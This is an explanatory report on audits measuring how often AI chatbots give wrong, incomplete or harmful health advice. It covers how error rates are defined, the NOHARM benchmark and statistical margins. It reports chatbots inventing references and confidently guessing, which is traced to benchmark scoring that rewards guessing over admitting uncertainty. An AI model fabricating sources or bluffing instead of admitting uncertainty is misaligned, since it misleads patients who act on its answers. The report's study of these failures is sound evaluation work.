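# How often AI chatbots give inaccurate or biased advice on health, nutrition, law and voting

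## What counts as a wrong or biased answer, and how error rates are measured

AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, are consumer products that answer questions in everyday language. Each one combines a chat window, a large language model ("model" below), the company's instructions, and tools such as web search. The model is a program that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and it generates the answer. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers have published many audits, which are studies that test a system from outside by asking it a fixed set of questions and grading the answers. The audits' error rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things as errors.

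### How many people ask

In June 2026, 51% of US adults said they use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) uses the same June survey, of 3,488 adults, and reports that 34% of all adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. The share falls from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. A quarter of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

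Other pollsters get similar figures. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

There is less evidence on legal questions. A British survey completed in January 2026 by the charity Justice and the Administrative Fairness Lab found that about a quarter of young people use AI for legal needs. According to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026), they commonly ask chatbots to explain jargon, draft complaints and check their lawyers' advice.

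For voting, the share of people found to use chatbots depends on the question. Three weeks before the November 2026 midterms, 8% of US adults, or some 20 million people, told Pew they were using chatbots for information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, covered politics in general, and only 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about it.

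### Kinds of error and bias

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot might say the polls close at 9 p.m. when they close at 8. A *fabricated citation* is a reference to a paper, web page or court case that does not exist. For example, a chatbot might give a tenant the case name, court and year for a ruling that no judge wrote.

An *omission* is the absence from an answer of something the person needed to know. For example, an answer about taking ibuprofen for a sore back might give the correct dose and contain only true statements, but fail to mention that the drug can cause bleeding in people who take blood thinners. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a medical answer as incomplete if the gap could lead a patient to make an unsafe choice or delay care they need. The paper also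 points out that omissions are dangerous because a reader can check a doubtful statement against another source, but nothing in an incomplete answer signals that anything is missing.

A *harmful answer* is one that could cause people injury, or make them lose money or a right, if they acted on it. An example is advising someone with crushing chest pain to rest and book an appointment for next week. Many false answers are harmless, such as giving the wrong year for the discovery of penicillin.

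*Bias* here means a systematic tilt in answers, either towards a political side or between groups of people who ask the same thing. In the first kind, a voter might ask what a ballot measure would do and get four paragraphs of the supporters' case and one line of the opponents'. In the second, two tenants might describe the same mould, and the one who mentions being an immigrant is advised to be patient while the other gets a draft letter to the housing authority. Neither answer gives false advice, so a grader who reads one answer at a time may see nothing wrong. Researchers find this second kind of bias by changing a single detail about the person asking and comparing many pairs of answers.

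### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to reproduce the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns. But a birthday missing from the text can't be predicted from other people's birthdays, even though the text contains many examples of sentences about birthdays.

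To make this precise, they compare writing with a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and label each as valid or not. Any model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

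The 2 comes from the half-and-half mix. The middle term is tiny for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and ordinary training keeps it small. So a model that cannot sort true from false on some subject will also write falsehoods about it, even if its training text contained no mistakes at all. A related result puts a number on this for facts without a pattern: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's appears often enough to be safe. A county's deadline for returning postal ballots is probably closer to the obscure birthday. (Real training text does contain mistakes, and models can repeat those too.)

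The second stage refines the model, often to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on the tests developers use to judge progress. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. On tests that give no credit, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

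Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. When *c* is zero, the average is *p*, so answering beats "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right. If the instructions state a threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), the average is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip), and 0.9 means 9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when the threshold is 0.75, because it gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. It should say "I don't know" when the threshold is 0.9, because answering would lose 1 point on average.

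Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to adopt such penalties and state them openly. They do not think hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But their theory has limits that matter for advice. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad, whether about a birthday or a drug dose, and it gives no error rate for medical or legal questions, so measuring those rates requires an audit.

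Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages and giving them to the model before it answers, which supplies facts the model may be missing. A model given the county's election page, for example, can take the deadline from the page instead of producing it from memory. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but a model that has learned to guess will still guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Retrieval also does little to prevent calculation errors. The page may be out of date or wrong, or the model may misread an accurate one.

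### One hundred answers and three error rates

Imagine that a chatbot answers 100 questions about common medicines, and that a careful pharmacist reads every answer. The numbers below are invented.

| What the pharmacist finds | Answers | Of these, potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 64 | 0 |
| A false statement only | 6 | 1 |
| An omission only | 24 | 5 |
| A false statement and an omission | 6 | 2 |
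| Total | 100 | 8 |

An audit that counts false statements reports an error rate of 12% (6 + 6), one that counts omissions reports 30% (24 + 6), and one that counts potential harm reports 8%. All three rates are correct, but an audit of false statements alone would miss five of the eight potentially harmful answers, because those five contain nothing false. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of chatbots, because a chatbot that gives very short answers is less likely to say something false but more likely to leave something out.

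The error rate also depends on how auditors count refusals. If the chatbot had declined to answer ten more questions, an auditor could count those refusals as failures, count them as safe responses, or leave them out.

### What else moves an audit's result

Early audits often left out details readers needed to judge them. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported basics such as the date of the questions, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts (the texts researchers typed in). The group then asked 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others about candidate rules, and a panel of 48 settled the final checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which has 12 items with 39 parts. The CHART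 Collaborative's *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), a companion article in the BMJ, gives the reasons for each part.

Many of those reasons concern the questions. Small changes in phrasing can change an answer, and patients do not phrase things as doctors do, so CHART calls for reporting the exact prompts, their source and the background of the people who wrote them. The choice of questions matters at least as much as their wording. Some auditors use adversarial prompts, questions worded to push a chatbot towards a wrong or unsafe answer. Error rates for these prompts will usually be higher than for ordinary questions, so they do not measure how likely a chatbot is to answer an ordinary question wrongly.

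It can be unclear exactly what a study tested, because companies can change the model behind a chatbot without announcing it. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, an audit with 44 parents' questions about vitamin D deficiency, warns that one chatbot name may cover different models over time. CHART therefore calls for studies to report the model version, the date and place of the questions, and the route of access. Many researchers query a model through an API, a programming connection, instead of the consumer app, and the two routes can give different answers. It also matters whether each question went into a fresh chat, because earlier exchanges can influence later ones.

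Asking each question only once is a weak basis for any percentage, as the three birthdays suggest. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* tested five chatbots over five days with 61 questions about a common vaginal infection. Every chatbot produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content. The researchers declined to treat their results as a stable ranking, and called for repeated answers and for graders who do not know which chatbot wrote each answer. Sample size also adds uncertainty. If the 100 questions in the invented example were a random sample, the 8% rate for harm would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

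CHART is a disclosure standard for health studies only. Researchers can comply with every item even if they ask each question once and grade the answers themselves, knowing which chatbot wrote each one, as long as they disclose this.

### Who grades the answers

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a second model do the grading. DeLucia and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University, tested how well models detect omissions in medical answers. They had Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini judge whether answers were complete, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale of potential harm or a checklist for each question. The models graded 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked the omissions, and 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a public test with clinician-written criteria.

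The AI graders did little better than chance. DeLucia and colleagues found AUC values from 0.49 to 0.66. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a hospital had used these graders to select answers for human review, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

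Even when an AI grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same gap in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different gaps in 30.2%. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The AI grader noted missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that might rule out lifting, such as preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). Both points sound reasonable, but a developer who fixed the answer using the AI grader's notes would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

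Changing only the grader's instructions can change the measured error rate. With the three-point scale and no examples, Llama flagged 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers. After the researchers added three worked examples and told it to search for gaps, it flagged 47%. The cut-off for "incomplete" also affects the error rate. In the first set, the researchers tolerated mild omissions, and 34% of answers counted as incomplete. In HealthBench, they required answers to meet three quarters of the criteria, and 77% counted as incomplete.

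This study has limitations too. For HealthBench, another model, GPT-4.1, decided which of the clinicians' criteria each answer met, so the "clinician" verdicts there come partly from a model. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons. The version of GPT-5 Mini dates from August 2025, and stronger models may grade better. The poor results on the first set, where no AI grader scored above 0.56, are harder to dismiss because clinicians marked the omissions directly.

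## Five chatbots asked 250 health questions prone to misinformation

In February 2025, Tiller, Marcon and colleagues asked each of five free chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 health questions. Two experts independently rated the 250 answers and found 124 of them (49.6%) problematic. BMJ Open published the audit, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, in April 2026.

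"Problematic" is a broader category than "wrong", the word used in headlines such as *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026). According to the publisher's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (BMJ Group), it covers any answer that could plausibly lead lay people to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters scored accuracy and completeness against criteria fixed in advance, and also looked for false balance, which means giving an unscientific claim the same standing as a scientific one. The 49.6% therefore combines false statements, omissions and potential harm, which the pharmacist in the invented example counted separately.

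The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each. The researchers chose these topics because misinformation about them is common, and worded the questions to push chatbots towards it. Half the questions were closed, usually with one correct answer, and half were open, typically calling for a list. Eickhoff gives "Which supplements are best for overall health?" as an example of an open question.

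### Open questions and weak topics

*Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports most of the counts below. The "somewhat problematic" figures for open and closed questions were calculated by subtraction.

| Rating | Open questions | Closed questions | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 | 75 | 126 (50.4%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 | 41 | 75 (30.0%) |
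| Highly problematic | 40 | 9 | 49 (19.6%) |
| Total | 125 | 125 | 250 |

Raters found 32% of the answers to open questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. Less serious problems were slightly more common in answers to closed questions. The gap in highly problematic answers matters for everyday use because people rarely ask true-or-false questions about their health.

In one open question, the researchers asked the chatbots for alternative therapies that work better than chemotherapy. HT World reported that the answers usually began by warning that alternatives can be harmful and may lack scientific support. They then listed some anyway, including acupuncture, herbal medicine and "cancer-fighting diets", and a few answers named clinics that oppose chemotherapy. A grader checking one sentence at a time might find little to correct, but the list implies that some alternatives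 work better than chemotherapy, which is false.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. On the audit's standardised scale, where lower is better, vaccines scored −2.57, cancer −2.12, stem cells +1.25, athletic performance +3.74 and nutrition +4.35. Eickhoff says roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. If that is right, those two topics account for about 25 of the 124 problematic answers. The other 99 or so came from the 150 answers on the remaining three topics, a rate of about two thirds. Eickhoff attributes the difference to the large, well-organised bodies of research on vaccines and cancer, whereas advice on diet and sport is full of conflicting claims and has thinner evidence behind it. Jeukendrup, who co-authored the audit and works in sports nutrition, adds in *When AI gets health questions wrong* that commercial claims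 and pseudoscience are widespread in both fields.

The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, one on anabolic steroids and one on alternative cancer treatments. By Ticong's count, 179 of the 250 answers recommended seeing a doctor or another expert, although the press release describes the answers as confident, with few caveats or disclaimers. Gemini made this recommendation most often (in 44 of its 50 answers) and ChatGPT least often (28). Grok made it in 37 answers despite having the worst ratings of the five, so advice to consult a professional is a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the answer.

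### What 50 answers can show about one chatbot

BMJ Group and Eickhoff both report a figure of 58% for Grok but disagree on what it measures. According to BMJ Group, 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic. Eickhoff gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI.

The counts support Eickhoff's version. The five chatbots together gave 49 highly problematic answers. If 29 of those were Grok's, the other four gave 20 between them, a rate of 10% against Grok's 58%. So wide a gap is hard to reconcile with the same press release's finding that answer quality did not differ significantly between chatbots. In Eickhoff's version, Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI gave 29, 26 and 25 of the 124 problematic answers, which leaves a plausible 44 for Gemini and DeepSeek. The press release almost certainly attached the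 right number to the wrong category. Grok still gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict, and Gemini gave the fewest.

Even the corrected figure is a loose estimate. For a share *p* based on *n* answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Grok's rate of 58% across 50 answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. ChatGPT's plausible range is 38% to 66%. The two chatbots differ by three answers, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one over the other.

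The formula gives a range of 43% to 56% for all 250 answers. That range is probably too narrow, because the chatbots all answered the same 50 questions, and if one answers a question badly, the others may well do so too. The formula also treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, but Tiller and colleagues wrote them to be difficult, which is the basis of the main objection to the audit.

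### Leading questions and ordinary ones

Tiller and colleagues accept that their adversarial prompts may have overstated how common problematic answers are, but they argue that real questions are often loaded too. In HT World, Tiller gives the example of a person who already believes in the benefits of raw milk and whose search terms reflect that belief. Jeukendrup similarly argues that fear, headlines and prior beliefs shape what people ask, so a test with only neutral questions would miss part of the risk.

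This defence shows that people ask loaded questions, but not how often. Without that share, nobody can convert 49.6% into an error rate for everyday use. Comparisons within the audit are more reliable because the researchers wrote the vaccine and nutrition questions to the same brief.

Chatbots handle some well-known myths easily. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* (2023), reviewers who didn't know the source of the answers rated ChatGPT's responses to 13 questions about common cancer myths as accurate 96.9% of the time, against 100% for the US National Cancer Institute's own answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths, including a version worded as a convinced believer might put it. All three models consistently rejected the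 myths, though their answers to that version were harder to read. So a false belief in the question doesn't always produce a bad answer, at least when the myth is famous. In Tiller's audit, requests for lists seem to have harmed the answers more than false beliefs in the questions did.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful comparison for ordinary questions. It used 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" and "What should I do when my child can't poop?" Of these, 91 came from a Google dataset of common searches, and the team generated the other 131 from a search engine in the same way to cover children's and women's health better.

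Between September and December 2024, the researchers pasted only the text of each question into the public websites of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Meta changed its model partway through, so 15 of the Llama answers came from version 3.0. Fifteen licensed doctors rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. To be acceptable, an answer had to be as good as a written reply from a board-certified doctor in the relevant specialty. The doctors could mark an answer as problematic if it was unsafe, contained something false or outdated, left out important information, failed to ask an essential question about the patient, or was badly written.

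Claude had the lowest share of answers rated problematic, at 21.6%, and Llama had the highest, at 43.2%. Unsafe answers, in which at least one element could harm a patient who acted on it, ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. With 222 answers per chatbot, the gap between Claude and Llama in problematic answers is too wide to be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, Claude's rate is between 16% and 27%, and Llama's is between 37% and 50%.

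Llama's 43.2% on ordinary questions is close to Tiller's 49.6% on loaded ones, but it doesn't answer the objection to Tiller's audit, because the two studies use "problematic" differently. Draelos's doctors could fail an answer about "period bleeding" because it did not ask whether the woman had already been through menopause, or fail a long answer because it put the critical point at the end. Tiller's raters asked whether an answer could lead someone to harm or to an ineffective treatment, so they would not necessarily have called either answer problematic. Draelos's "unsafe" category is a closer match, though narrower, and its 5% to 13% is well below both Tiller's 49.6% and the 19.6% that Tiller's raters found highly problematic. Loaded wording and misinformation-prone topics probably explain much of the difference, but the audits also used different models and raters.

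Draelos and colleagues' rates don't cover all health questions either, because they left out requests for general knowledge, such as whether adults can catch hand-foot-and-mouth disease from a child. They focused on requests for advice because acting on advice carries more risk. Only one doctor rated each question, so we can't tell how much the figures depend on the grader's strictness. But strictness can't easily explain some of the failures. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) cites answers, apparently from this study, that recommended water for infants and left out emergency precautions about miscarriage.

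The Penn State study *Calling Doctor GPT* found an average accuracy of nearly 76% on everyday health questions, according to Yesil (2026) in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*. Answers on obstetrics and on ear, nose and throat problems scored higher, while internal medicine, neurology and dermatology produced frequent errors. The average covers ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. ChatGPT-3.5 is old and Llama 3 8B is small, so both are weak by recent standards, and the 76% doesn't describe any chatbot a person is likely to use today. Yesil may be right that a 24% error rate is unacceptable for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, but accuracy on general questions doesn't measure triage, where a vague answer may still send the person to hospital in time.

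None of these audits shows how often human experts would fail the same test. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compares experts with chatbots on questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 17.34% of the experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5.36% of the chatbots'. They considered 9.84% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots' (half of the incorrect ones). The scoring may have favoured chatbots, because answers that lacked key information counted as incorrect and busy surgeons may write much shorter answers. Still, Draelos and colleagues held chatbots to the standard of a good written reply from a specialist, which real specialists may not always meet.

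### Newer models

Tiller and Draelos both tested chatbots that their makers have since replaced. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), the largest of the newer audits in this report, covers patients' questions about lungs and breathing. Its first round collected 150 answers from each of three models.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
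|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major factual error | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

Grok came last again, and this time the sample was large enough to distinguish it from ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether the newer models are safer. Their rates of major safety errors, 3.3% to 10.0%, overlap with the 5% to 13% of answers that Draelos's doctors called unsafe in late 2024. But a careless answer about breathing problems is riskier than one about pregnancy acne, and the two studies defined unsafe answers differently.

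Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested four chatbots on a common wrist injury, damage to the cartilage and ligaments on the little-finger side (the TFCC). On 3 August 2026 they entered 11 phrases that people had searched for on Google, such as "tfcc tear" and "tfcc surgery", without rewording them. Clinical experts found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of the 44 answers (18%). Four of these answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The experts considered none of the 44 answers potentially harmful.

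A patient could easily miss these errors. Some answers presented an MRI scan as definitive confirmation of the injury, but these scans often show damage in wrists that don't hurt. A review that Ying and colleagues cite found abnormalities in 15% of symptom-free people under 30 and in 49% of those aged 70 or over. A person with a worrying scan report could therefore think the scan alone had settled the diagnosis, though a doctor would still need to examine the wrist. Other answers were wrong about braces or the stability of the joint.

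The absence of harmful answers is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. If 5% of such answers were harmful, the lowest rate in Draelos's audit, the chance of finding none in 44 would be about 10% (0.95^44). Ying and colleagues could therefore have found none by chance even if nothing had improved since 2024. The clean records of ChatGPT and Perplexity rest on only 11 answers each, collected once.

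*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three chatbots on 20 questions about rosacea, a chronic inflammation of facial skin, taken from the question-and-answer site Quora. A dermatologist who did not know which model had written each answer scored its accuracy from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.40 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.35 for ChatGPT-5.2 and 3.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are good scores, but a high average can include an occasional bad answer, and a second dermatologist might have scored the answers differently.

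*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) tested five chatbots on 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The researchers found potentially harmful content from all five, and no significant difference in safety between any two.

### Invented medical references

Readers who see a reference with a journal title and a year may take it as proof and not check it. Fabricated references were an early and well-documented fault of ChatGPT. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and looked up all 115 references. They reported high rates of both invented and inaccurate references.

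Uçar and colleagues cite another early test, in which researchers asked chatbots for the studies behind published systematic reviews. 39.6% of ChatGPT-3.5's references were made up, as were 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini.

In early 2025, Tiller and colleagues tested the chatbots' references by asking for ten scientific sources with each closed question. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. None of the chatbots gave a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The faults included wrong authors, dead links and papers that do not exist. A real paper with a missing author also lowers the score, so the 40% doesn't mean that the chatbots invented the other 60%.

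The rosacea audit found that chatbots still invented references in December 2025, at least with web search switched off. After each answer, Uçar and colleagues asked the model for full citations of "the specific external references used". They searched for all 298 references in PubMed, an index of medical research, and in Google Scholar. ChatGPT-5.2 supplied references for all 20 questions, and in the lists that contained invented references, between 18.2% and 50.0% of the entries were invented. DeepSeek-V3.2 also supplied references for every question, and the equivalent range was 10.0% to 58.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, and only one of its six lists contained an invented reference.

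With search off, the models had not consulted any external references, so they had none to disclose when the follow-up question asked for them. A model that guesses will invent plausible titles, much as DeepSeek-V3 made up a birthday for Adam Kalai. Claude often named no source, which was the better response here, even though its rosacea answers scored lowest for accuracy. The other two models invented more references, so judging the three by the length of their reference lists would have favored those two.

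A chatbot with web search can link to pages it has retrieved. Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, found no fabricated links in answers about the HPV vaccine, though some links were dead. But a working link shows only that the page exists. In the wrist audit, where search was available by default, Copilot gave source links in 5 of its 11 answers, and 4 of the 11 were inaccurate. ChatGPT 5.5 gave links in only one of its 11 answers, and the experts found no inaccurate statements in any of them.

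## Medical recommendations that could cause severe harm

Most of the audits above gave each answer a single verdict. In December 2025, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring scheme for comparing models. Researchers using it check each recommendation in an answer separately and estimate how badly each mistake could hurt the patient. The figures below come from the paper's fourth version, dated 13 July 2026, which compares 20 models and four AI tools built for clinicians. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

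### A hundred questions from doctors to specialists

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where a primary care doctor can write to a specialist about a patient and get a written reply based on the medical record. From 16,399 of these electronic consultations, Wu and colleagues kept the 4,356 recent ones that had a reply, and three physicians picked out 149 candidates. They changed ages, lab values and other details to protect patients' identities. Specialists then reviewed the cases, and a single rejection excluded a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties such as cardiology and dermatology.

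The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants of these cases. For each case, a model generated 20 possible changes, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Specialists then chose ten that change how the case reads but should not affect the advice.

The researchers asked eight models to list appropriate and inappropriate actions a doctor might take in each case. After merging near-duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, including tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up visits. A panel of 29 physicians, including 23 specialists, rated the actions. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

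### Scoring one answer

The ratings run from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the benefit is uncertain, so neither recommending the action nor leaving it out counts as harmful.

An error is more severe the further its score is from the middle of the scale. A 7 or a 3 is mild, an 8 or a 2 is moderate, and a 9 or a 1 is severe. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. Otherwise it drops one level. The raters considered medical harm to the patient and ignored costs.

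Wu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simplified case, an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good answer recommends a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and explains which symptoms mean the patient should return. A bad one might recommend advanced imaging, opioids or a trip to the emergency department. The answer and ratings in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Action | Rating | Weight | In the answer? |
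|---|---|---|---|
| Order a urine test | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Prescribe a standard antibiotic | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Explain when to come back | 8 | 8 | No |
| Order advanced imaging | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Send to the emergency department | 2 | 8 | No |
| Prescribe opioids | 1 | 24 | No |

Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. The main score combines two measures. *Recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, here (8 + 24) ÷ (8 + 24 + 8), or 80%. *Precision* is the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that are appropriate, here (8 + 24) ÷ (8 + 24 + 1), or 97%. The score, called F1, is

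2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which gives 0.88. If the answer had left out the antibiotic, its score for the case would have been zero, because any severe error cancels the rest. The case would also have counted towards the system's rate of potential severe harm. The researchers penalise very long answers, since a model could otherwise raise its recall by listing everything it can think of.

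The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, published by ARISE, the research network that runs the benchmark, includes a sample answer about a real case of a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. The advice in the answer is to refer the patient urgently to an allergist and give no more doses until the allergist agrees.

AI models grade the answers. DeLucia and colleagues found AI graders poor at spotting omissions, but here the grader only has to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians have already decided matter. Wu and colleagues compared the grader's decisions with 1,410 made by three physicians. Agreement between the grader and the physicians was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves.

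### Severe errors by system

Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, list the rates for all 24 systems. These are some of them:

| System | Cases with potential for severe harm |
|---|---|
| AMBOSS LiSA (for clinicians) | 2.9% |
| Doximity Ask (for clinicians) | 4.8% |
| OpenEvidence (for clinicians) | 5.1% |
| Glass Health (for clinicians) | 5.4% |
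| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.6% |
| Doing nothing | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best general-purpose model and Llama 4 Maverick the worst. The rates are less precise than 1,100 tasks would suggest, because a model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others too. For *N* tasks in groups of *m*, with a correlation ρ within each group, the number of independent tasks they are worth is roughly

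*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Each group has 11 tasks, the original case and its ten variants. Wu and colleagues estimate ρ at about 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent tasks. This gives GPT-5.5's rate a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Llama is far too wide for chance to explain, but chance could explain many of the gaps in the middle of the table.

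The 37% for doing nothing covers only the cases in which all three raters agreed that leaving out some action could cause severe harm. If four fifths of each model's severe errors were omissions, GPT-5.5 would have missed a vital action in about 7 of every 37 such cases, and Llama in about 20. Some of these omissions may not be real, because the grader can mark an action as missing when the answer only implies it.

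A separate study of 21 general-purpose models also found incomplete answers. According to Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the models were good at naming the final diagnosis in 29 published cases. But each model failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) more than 80% of the time. Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out, so they may not test for a condition that is missing from it.

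Newer models were not always safer in NOHARM. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower rate of severe error than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek R1 (15.4%) had a lower rate than DeepSeek V4 Pro (19.0%). Chance may explain this, but both older models were among the eight that suggested actions for the physicians to assess. That could have helped them, since a model is probably more likely to recommend actions it had already suggested. Among the stronger half of the models, Wu and colleagues found almost no relation between scores on general capability tests and rates of severe error.

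All four clinical tools use retrieval to draw on medical literature. As a group, they outperformed the four best general models under every prompt the researchers tried. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools. The clinical tools' advantage may not hold on other tests. Vishwanath and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2026 that general-purpose models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

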